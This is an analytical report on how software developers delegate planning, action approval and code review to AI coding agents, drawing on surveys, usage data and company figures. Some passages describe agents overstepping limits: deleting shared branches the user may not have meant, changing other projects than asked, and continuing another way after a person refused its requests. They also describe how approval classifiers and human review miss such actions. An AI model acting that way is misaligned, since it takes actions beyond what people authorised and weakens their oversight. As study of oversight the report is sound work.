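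The classifiers can also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that they agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which leaves room for many errors. Random errors would make the division of labor look less sharp than it is. Suppose a classifier credits one decision in ten to the wrong side. The measured share is then 0.9 times the true share plus 0.1 times the remainder, so a measured 70% implies a true share of 75%, and a measured 20% implies 12.5%. Errors that favor one side are more worrying because they could move the measured planning share in either direction, and averaging would not reveal them.

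### Signs that planning is moving

Anthropic's study gives only one planning figure for the whole seven months, so we can't tell whether people were making more of the planning decisions in October than in April. It did track other measures over that period, such as the share of sessions spent fixing broken code, which fell from 33% to 19%. The evidence of change in planning comes from other data, most of which covers how often people involve AI in planning, not who decides.

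The largest change is inside Anthropic, which compared 200,000 of its staff's Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Anthropic reported that the share involving code design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share involving new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. Human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the longest chain of actions without human input grew from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2.

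The tenfold rise started from almost nothing, in the month when Anthropic introduced Claude Code to the public. Some of it may reflect people learning what a new tool was good for. The percentages are shares of use, so they don't show how much planning people did with Claude in total, or how much they still did without it. In interviews for the same study, staff said they kept most design work for themselves because it depends on taste and knowledge of the organisation. That is consistent with the rise if people had begun to plan with Claude while still choosing the plan themselves.

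Growth at other companies looks slower. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, worked with Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago to study developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that requests about architecture, the overall structure of a program, grew by 52%, compared with 15% for the look and layout of interfaces. But the average user also sent 44% more messages overall. If the two figures use the same basis, most of the growth in architecture requests came from people using AI more for everything, and architecture's share of messages rose by only about 6% (1.52 divided by 1.44).

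Melas-Kyriazi offers two explanations for the growth in architecture requests. AI-generated code makes projects larger, so there is more structure to manage, and better models may make developers more willing to use agents for architecture work. Only the second would mean that people are handing over design work they used to do themselves. After a new model was released, developers first sent more requests of the kind they were already sending, and began to ask for more complex work only after four to six weeks. A survey taken soon after a release could easily miss a change in what people delegate.

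### How much a request leaves open

Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 rates how much latitude Claude had in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), and compares the ratings across types of output. Calculations, translations and short factual answers scored lowest, because the request largely determines the result. Websites, apps, games and presentations scored highest. Someone who asks for a website in one sentence leaves its layout, wording and many of its features to Claude, perhaps without thinking of them as decisions.

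People also gave Claude more latitude in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in the company's chat and Cowork products (Cowork is an agent for office work). This was true for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points. About a third of it arose because people make different things with Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more when making the same kinds of things. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code.

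Claude Code users more often run the strongest models, which might explain the difference. But a gap of 0.26 points on the five-point scale remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with its mid-sized model, Sonnet. Moving from a chat window to an agent therefore seems to make people give up some judgment, even if the model stays the same. The effect is modest, and people who write blog posts in a coding tool may be unusual. Their single prompt might also contain a full outline. And because the scale doesn't separate planning from execution, a high score could mean that Claude chose what a website was for, or only how to build it.

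### Is asking for a plan only advice?

Someone who asks an AI for a plan is often only asking for advice, which they can ignore. Whether they have delegated the plan depends on what happens once it exists. The agent has given advice if it waits while the person compares approaches and rewrites half of the steps, but the person has delegated the plan if the agent starts work unless someone stops it. A person who approves three pages after reading only the first has partly delegated the plan, and the developer who got single-blind review without noticing had also approved a plan.

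*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale that separates these cases. At level 1, AI has no part in the task. At level 2 it makes suggestions, and at level 3 it does the work but needs the developer's approval before the result takes effect. At level 4 it decides and goes ahead unless the developer objects, and at level 5 it works with minimal human involvement. Developers begin to delegate the decision at level 4, because their approval becomes optional. The researchers used three language models to infer the highest level each of 448 Microsoft developers would accept for each task, based on what the developers had written about where they did and didn't want AI. On a sample, two human coders agreed closely with the models.

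The median answer was level 2 for design and planning, and level 3 for development, quality work and infrastructure. One developer wrote that in planning AI "can support but shouldn't lead", since a mistake there can derail a whole project. Across all kinds of work, 26% of the answers allowed AI to decide without required approval. So the sceptic is mostly right about these developers, who wanted advice on design and were more willing to delegate other work.

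Their answers may be older than the paper. Choudhuri and colleagues sent their survey to 8,000 developers and received 860 usable responses, then removed 412 people who had written too little to classify. The first two figures match those in *AI Where It Matters*, the Microsoft survey of July 2025, so the two papers probably share their data. If so, developers expressed the limit on planning before the stronger models of late 2025 came out. They may also relax that limit under pressure, because they were more willing to let AI decide when they found a task mentally demanding.

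Asking for a plan can even be a way to keep control, because it gives an experienced developer something to correct before any code exists. In an earlier study, Sarkar examined 1,000 organisations that use Cursor, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. Nearly two thirds of developers' first messages to the agent asked it to write code, the trade publication LeadDev reports. The rest asked it to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan, and more experienced developers were more likely to open with these requests. If asking for a plan were a sign of giving up judgment, we would expect the reverse, since inexperienced developers have more reason to lean on the agent. But a first message shows only how a session began, and some of the developers who asked for code straight away may already have had a plan.

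The sceptic's point also applies to the decision counts. In the Claude Code study, the model had to attribute each decision to either the person or Claude, even when Claude drafted a plan and the person approved it. Claude's 30% may therefore include advice that people considered before accepting, and the people's 70% may include approvals they gave without much thought.

### Who controls the design in practice

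For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers use agents on their own tasks for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 other developers. They did both studies between August and October 2025, and all the participants had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", which means accepting what the AI writes without reviewing it carefully.

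Eleven of the 13 developers controlled the design of what they were building. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. The remaining two were only debugging, so they had no new design to control. Two developers worked with agents on plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer set out a three-step change to a program and told the agent to do "just step 1".

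In the survey, 50 of the 99 respondents mentioned that they drove the requirements and design themselves. Huang and colleagues counted 28 answers that described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan and 2 that described them as unsuitable. For high-level planning, 13 answers described them as suitable and 23 as unsuitable. Several respondents who used agents for planning described long discussions with them, and one asked the agent to challenge a proposal. Twelve respondents said that agents couldn't replace human decision-making, and none said that they could.

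The invitations went to people active in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They are probably keener on agents than most developers, so their reluctance to hand over design is more telling. But people may supervise an agent more closely when a researcher is watching, and 45 minutes is too short to see how they work when they are tired.

All 13 of these developers controlled the implementation in some way, and the nine who were working on code in their own field read every change the agent made. This can be consistent with the figure of only 20% in Anthropic's data, because a developer who checks the agent's code and keeps it controls what goes into the program even though the agent made most of the execution decisions. The three who let agents lead the implementation on unfamiliar tasks mostly watched how the program behaved and stepped in over particular choices, such as rejecting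 extra software the agent proposed to install.

### Heavy users hand over more of the plan

A year later, some of this had changed. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, 171 of whom used coding agents at least monthly. They asked respondents who should do each of 19 tasks, on a five-point scale from the human alone to the agent alone. The table groups the 171 users' answers for eight of the tasks.

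| Task | Human alone or mainly | Both about equally | Agent mainly or alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Deciding when and why to clean up code | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
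| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes of alternatives | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The first six rows all count as planning as defined here, but the answers range from overwhelmingly human to leaning towards the agent. People want to set the goal and the standard of proof themselves, but they are much more willing to let the agent break the work into steps.

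To judge what had changed, Ververs and colleagues studied the 2025 writings of four prominent programmers who had adopted agents early, and predicted how the four would have answered the questions put to users in 2026. Most of the predictions matched the 2026 users' answers, but two clearly did not. The four programmers decided for themselves how to split up the work and which information mattered, whereas the 2026 users shared these decisions with their agents. This is the best evidence that planning decisions shifted toward agents between the two years, but it compares four bloggers with a mostly German sample recruited through LinkedIn and the researchers' own contacts.

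The survey also asked what people were comfortable delegating completely, from small, precisely defined tasks to open-ended ones with few instructions. People who didn't use agents mostly chose small, well-defined tasks. Almost all the heavy users were comfortable delegating substantial coding, and they also delegated much more of the decision-making.

This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose experienced developers kept control of the design. Both findings may hold, because a person can make the highest-level decisions in a plan and delegate the rest. A respondent to the 2026 survey wrote, "I state the outcome and non-negotiable constraints", and left the agent to research, plan, build and verify. On unfamiliar or subtle work, this person wanted the agent to bring back only a few important decisions. Someone who works like this could truthfully claim to control the design, even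 though a model that counted the planning decisions in the transcript might attribute most of them to the agent.

The studies' dates matter too. Huang and colleagues finished their observations in October 2025, a month before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which Ververs and colleagues credit with making agents reliable enough for wide use. Some of the caution Huang and colleagues saw was a response to agents that went wrong on long tasks. The studies also differed in what they measured, as one recorded what people did in front of an observer and the other asked what they would be comfortable delegating. Developers who are comfortable delegating open-ended tasks may still rarely do so.

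It is less clear whether heavy use causes people to delegate more decisions. In the 2026 survey, 68% of agent users agreed that they let AI do more of their work as they gained experience, which suggests it does. The Microsoft developers with more AI experience also accepted more autonomy from it, but so did those who were more comfortable with risk. Neither survey followed anyone over time, so the heaviest users may be people who trusted agents from the start.

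Ververs and colleagues doubt that it is useful to ask how much autonomy people give up. They think the real issue is whether the agent interprets the request as the developer meant it, and whether the developer understands what the resulting code will do. Their respondents' preferences give this some support. On a familiar task with an easily checked result, 34% of agent users would rather work closely with the agent than divide the work, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements. A plan developed over an hour of discussion may not have one author, so a research method that must credit each decision to either the person or the agent is likely to be least reliable on the hardest work.

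## Approving an agent's actions and stepping in while it works

Once an agent starts carrying out a plan, the person can still control it by approving or refusing actions before they happen, or by interrupting it. Both take attention, and someone has to stay at the keyboard if the agent asks about every command. But an agent that never asks can delete a database before anyone notices.

### How permission works

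In manual mode, Claude Code can read and search files freely, but it asks for permission before it edits a file or runs most commands. The user sees the proposed action and can allow it, refuse it or tell the program not to ask again. Users can also write allow rules, which approve a class of actions in advance, such as running a code formatter, and deny rules, which block a class. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks.

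Some allow rules permit much more than they seem to. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" lets an agent run a script that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that many had rules broad enough to permit almost anything.

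OpenAI's Codex relies on a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections an agent can reach. OpenAI's documentation describes three common policies for when Codex requests approval: before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, or never.

OpenAI and Anthropic now let a second model answer an agent's requests for approval. Users of OpenAI's Codex previously had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Under the new option, a separate agent approves or denies each request that would cross the sandbox boundary. After a denial, the main agent has to find a safer route or ask the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude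 Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

| Arrangement | What runs without asking the person | Judgment left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Reading and searching | Whether each edit or command is safe and fits the task |
| Allow rules | Anything that matches a rule | Which kinds of action are safe in general, and each action outside the rules |
| Sandbox with requests at its boundary | Everything inside the sandbox | Where to put the boundary, and whether each exception is justified |
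| Review by a second model | Whatever the model passes | What the model should block, and the cases it sends back |
| Full auto-approval | Nearly everything | Whether to start the agent, when to interrupt it and whether to accept the result |

Further down the table, the person judges fewer individual actions and more kinds of action that they haven't seen yet. They can interrupt the agent under any of these arrangements, but under full auto-approval, interrupting is the only way to stop an action that no deny rule covers.

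### How approval and interruption change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions to examine how long agents work alone and how people supervise them. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

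The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic therefore attributes it partly to growing trust and more ambitious tasks, and concludes that models could handle more freedom than people give them. Elapsed time is a rough measure of this freedom, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

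The experienced users in these figures used the agent unusually often. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. These users may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start. Because manual approval was the default at the time, some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from users taking time to change the setting.

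An agent sometimes stops on its own to let the person decide. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. These stops let the person make planning decisions, but only those the model treats as open.

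### Are experienced users watching, or just looking less?

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is evidence against the explanation that people simply pay less attention as they gain experience, since we would then expect them to interrupt less. It isn't conclusive, because experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Auto-approval and interruption also both rise on average, but that doesn't show that the same people do both.

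Some interruptions don't require close attention. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that they were following the work. But 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a person can notice that a program has hung just by glancing at the screen.

Experienced users probably step in about as often as new ones, since a rough estimate suggests that their extra interruptions make up for the refusals that auto-approval removes. People refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. If a turn contained five prompts, someone who answered them all would refuse at least one in about 14% of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). Moving another 20% of sessions to auto-approval would then remove refusals from about 3% of all turns, while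 interruptions rose by about 4 percentage points. With ten prompts per turn, it would remove refusals from about 5% of all turns. The estimate doesn't cover what experienced users miss.

The comparison also assumes that people were paying attention when they approved each step. An approval rate of 97% doesn't show that they weren't, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic tested this more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice coding environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it was measuring. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

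The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, so the true rate for developers at work could be much higher than 13.6%. The decline within sessions is stronger evidence because the setting was equally artificial throughout, although people who click quickly are probably also more likely to reach 50 prompts. Someone who has stopped reading the prompts loses little scrutiny by turning on auto-approval.

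Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A gap this large suggests that people focus on what the agent will do and accept most of its decisions about how to do it, though plans may also contain more to disagree with, and someone who asks for a plan has already chosen to look at it.

### Handing the approval to a second model

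Claude Code's auto mode delegates approval of riskier actions to a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, while shell commands, web requests and other riskier actions go to the classifier. The classifier sees the person's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence the result. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the person.

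The classifier has to determine whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user might have meant only the copies on their own computer, so auto mode is designed to block a deletion like this.

Auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and it covers only flagged sessions.

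The classifier did worse in an earlier test on real cases, missing about nine (17%) of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the person as having consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history. A user who reviewed the action carefully would know what they had meant. Anthropic therefore says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

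### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they handle permission requests, then built a survey from the answers. The survey drew 115 eligible respondents, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil.

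About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Most looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and at unexpected requests (64%). More than half (56%) said they would never give an agent full administrator access. But a third admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the real share is higher. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

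69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents during the work, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so some people do both, presumably on different tasks. One interviewee was comfortable leaving an agent alone to write tests inside a single folder.

All of this is self-reported. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which 86% of testers approved a dangerous command. The two groups were different, and the testers had less at stake, but people probably also overestimate how closely they check what they approve.

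Wu and colleagues asked their 203 respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often or very often. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Reviewing an agent's code carefully seems to be a separate habit from reviewing its actions. Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often or very often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a gap that could easily be chance.

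Data from Wu and colleagues also help test whether people who give agents more freedom compensate by being more careful elsewhere. The researchers paired each of 11 development activities with each of the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 pairs, people who gave agents more autonomy in the activity also approved the action without close review more often. They were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This supports the view that many people who delegate more also check less, at least when reviewing individual actions.

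People who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely. Approving without close review isn't always a mistake, because some requests are familiar and harmless.

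These people may have been watching the agent instead. In the same survey, 57% said they watched its output and intervened when necessary, and Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that attention moves from approval to monitoring. They didn't test it. But the reasons people gave for intervening suggest that watching does a different job:

| Reason for intervening | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
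| The agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the person requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The three most common reasons for interrupting concern what the person wanted, while permission prompts are mainly for checking whether an action is safe. An experienced user who interrupts more often may keep good control of the plan and still miss a dangerous command, which can take effect before anyone can interrupt. So the rise in interruptions is better evidence that people still supervise the direction of the work than that they have found another way to check each action.

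Permission settings are also a poor way to tell an agent what you want. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another, debugging with Codex, refused several of its requests. The agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Refusing a command doesn't tell the agent whether the person objects to the whole approach or only to that command.

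### Small tasks in place of close watching

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes developers who neither approved every step nor watched the agent closely. The researchers interviewed 17 people who used agents for professional work, most of them very experienced programmers. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe work with much weaker agents than those available when the paper came out in June 2026.

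The interviewees supervised agents in four ways: they set limits and gave standing instructions before a task, planned the work with the agent, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the result. They rarely monitored in real time, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning. Some looked only for crude signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent would keep going wrong after a correction, and so would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

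For production software, which real users depend on, these developers usually delegated only small tasks with clear limits. One said an agent could typically finish such a task in "a few dozen seconds to a minute". They broke larger jobs into pieces that touched few files and that they could test separately. They gave agents much more freedom on prototypes. One developer let agents run for 20 to 25 minutes, and another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" if the result only had to work in a demonstration.

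Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks explain the lack of monitoring, since there is little to watch in a run that lasts a minute. If they are right, people can monitor the agent less without giving up much judgment, because they have already decided where each task begins and ends. The short median turn in Claude Code, 45 seconds, could therefore mean that people don't trust the agent with more, or that they divide the work so that they don't have to watch it.

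This way of keeping control requires the person to divide the work. Many of the agent users Ververs and colleagues surveyed would leave that to the agent. A developer who does so and also stops watching the agent has to rely much more on the final review.

### Falling corrections at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have been stepping in less. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude fell steadily for a year, even on open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on those problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

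In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, then left nearly all of the investigation to it. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

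This decline and the finding that experienced users interrupt more can both be true. The decline comes from following a single company as its models improved, while the other finding comes from comparing experienced users with new ones over a few months. The staff figures for 2025 also count interventions per session, which can fall because sessions contain fewer turns, whereas the figures for experienced users count interruptions per turn.

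The success rate isn't independent evidence that the staff were right to step in less. A Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. If an engineer stops checking and misses a mistake, the transcript may contain no correction and no sign of failure, so the model could record a success. Inattention could therefore both lower the correction rate and raise the success rate.

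Anthropic also warns that monthly changes in the mix of tasks can cause short-term swings, but only an extreme change could produce the whole increase. For example, if Claude had always succeeded on 80% of the easier open-ended problems and 20% of the harder ones, the easier problems would have had to grow from 10% to 90% of the total for the overall rate to rise from 26% to 74%. Better models are a more likely explanation for most of the rise, especially as staff may have responded to them by delegating harder problems. Having people who took no part in the sessions examine a sample of the results would help show how much of the fall in corrections comes from better work and how much from engineers checking less.

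## Deciding whether AI-made work is good enough to use

When engineers step in less while an agent works, more depends on how they check the result. Most software teams put each change through the same few checks, and the records of those checks give some evidence of who judged the work. A researcher deciding whether to believe a finding may have no fixed procedure.

### From generated code to code in use

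A person or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, a page that shows which lines the change adds and removes. Automated tests run the new code and check whether it does what it should. Reviewers, who can be people or AI tools, read the change, comment on it, and approve it or ask for corrections. Someone merges it into the team's shared code, and deployment puts it into service. On GitHub, administrators can block merging until the tests pass and someone other than the author has approved the change.

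| Check | What it can catch | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Behavior that differs from what the tests expect | Whoever wrote the tests, which may be the agent |
| Automated review | Bugs and security flaws that a model recognises | The person who reads its comments, or the AI reviewer if its approval counts |
| Human review | The same faults, and whether the team should want the change at all | The reviewer |
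| Merging | Changes that haven't passed the required checks | Whoever merges, or whoever wrote the rules for automatic merging |

Whoever writes a test decides what the code must do, so nobody has to make that decision when the test passes. If the agent wrote both the code and the test, a pass may show only that the two agree. Most of the agent users that Ververs and colleagues surveyed wanted people to define what counts as evidence that code works. Anyone who wants this but lets an agent write the tests has to read them.

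### How much of the code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. The 80% figure is probably a little low because some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

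Other AI companies give similar figures. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, but added that it was hard to know what percentage AI didn't write, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The companies may not count AI-written code in the same way, so the differences between their figures mean little.

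These shares give almost no information about who judged the code. Suppose Claude writes two changes of 500 lines each. An engineer reads every line of the first and tries it on real data, while an AI reviewer approves the second and no person looks at it. Both changes count equally toward AI's share, which would stay at 80% even if the company stopped reviewing code altogether. Pichai's statement, quoted in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026), is more informative because it describes the code as "approved by engineers", though an engineer could approve code after reading it for an hour or for a few seconds.

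The volume of code makes close reading harder. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity matters to a reviewer, because a useless line takes about as long to read as a valuable one. The number of merges per day has also grown more than tenfold, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

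### How often people use AI output as it comes

Another way to look for human judgment is to ask how much people change AI output before they use it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. Respondents said they used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6% that they left completely unchanged. They said they revised another 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

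The sample represents American workers in general, and the editing figures combine ten kinds of task, including keeping records, reading documents and analysing data. Epoch AI's report gives separate figures for software only on how much people use AI. Of the workers who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that task and 10% let it do most or all of the work, the highest shares for any of the ten tasks. Engineers may edit AI's work more or less than other workers do. In METR's early-2025 trial, most developers reported making major changes to AI's code, but they were using much weaker tools.

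Light editing can also follow either careful checking or very little. An accountant might check a table for an hour and find nothing to change, or fix a typo in a summary she hasn't understood. Edits are even harder to interpret with coding agents, because an engineer who dislikes an agent's code can tell the agent to rewrite it, then use the second version unchanged. A survey about edits could miss that she rejected the first version.

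### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how code review changes as AI writes more code comes from one company's records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

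The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and review had changed too:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
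| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People didn't review less code in total, because the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If the "before" shares also describe early 2025, the number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, even though their share fell from 39% to 21% (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 = 1.7). On the same assumption, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32%.

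Reviewers couldn't keep up, even though the company had 1.5 times as many of them as before. Each handled about twice as many pull requests. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, and reviewers approved most of the extra ones without comment. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 63 hours to finish before the surge, 114 at its peak and 73 in 2026. We wouldn't expect such a delay if reviewers had simply found less to say, though a silent approval can follow careful reading, and an AI reviewer may already have made the obvious comments. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review.

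Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI's code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. So the drop in human review at this company probably had more to do with volume and policy than with who wrote each change.

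Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A reviewer who approves a change without comment still decides to accept it, however quickly, but when software approves it automatically, the only human decision is the earlier one to allow changes of that kind.

This company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it, so review has probably changed less at most other companies.

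### What a steady revert rate shows

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) fell slightly even as human review shrank. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, because if many of the changes that skipped human review had been badly broken, engineers would have had to undo them.

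More changes can go wrong even when the revert rate stays the same. If a company grows from 1,000 pull requests a month, 20 of them reverts, to 3,100 with 62 reverts, the rate is still 2%, but about three times as many changes have gone wrong. He and colleagues found that reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than pull requests overall (1.4 times compared with 1.8 times at the level of AI use in April 2026).

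Engineers can also repair a fault by adding a new fix, which leaves the revert rate unchanged. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, growing faster than any other type of pull request. The researchers had no records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. One of their checks suggests that AI-authored changes weren't causing a surge in repairs. Within a week of merging such a change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store for one project's code), but also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

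The revert rate misses damage that takes longer to appear, such as a security hole nobody has found or code that works today but will be hard to change next year. The overall rate also combines changes that a person reviewed with changes that only an AI tool reviewed. Comparing the two groups would better show whether the missing human judgment mattered, provided the comparison accounted for companies sending their riskiest changes to people.

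### Who reviews agents' work on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub projects, a much larger sample than one company offers. At least 100 users had starred each project, a rough sign of popularity. Of the pull requests, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, 59% had reviews only from AI tools, 10% only from people, and 31% from both, so people reviewed about 16% of all the pull requests.

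In projects for which Duma and colleagues had pull requests by both agents and humans, their counts imply that people reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. Much of the missing review therefore seems to come from projects where people review little of anything, which makes it weaker evidence of wholesale delegation than it looks by itself. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human work.

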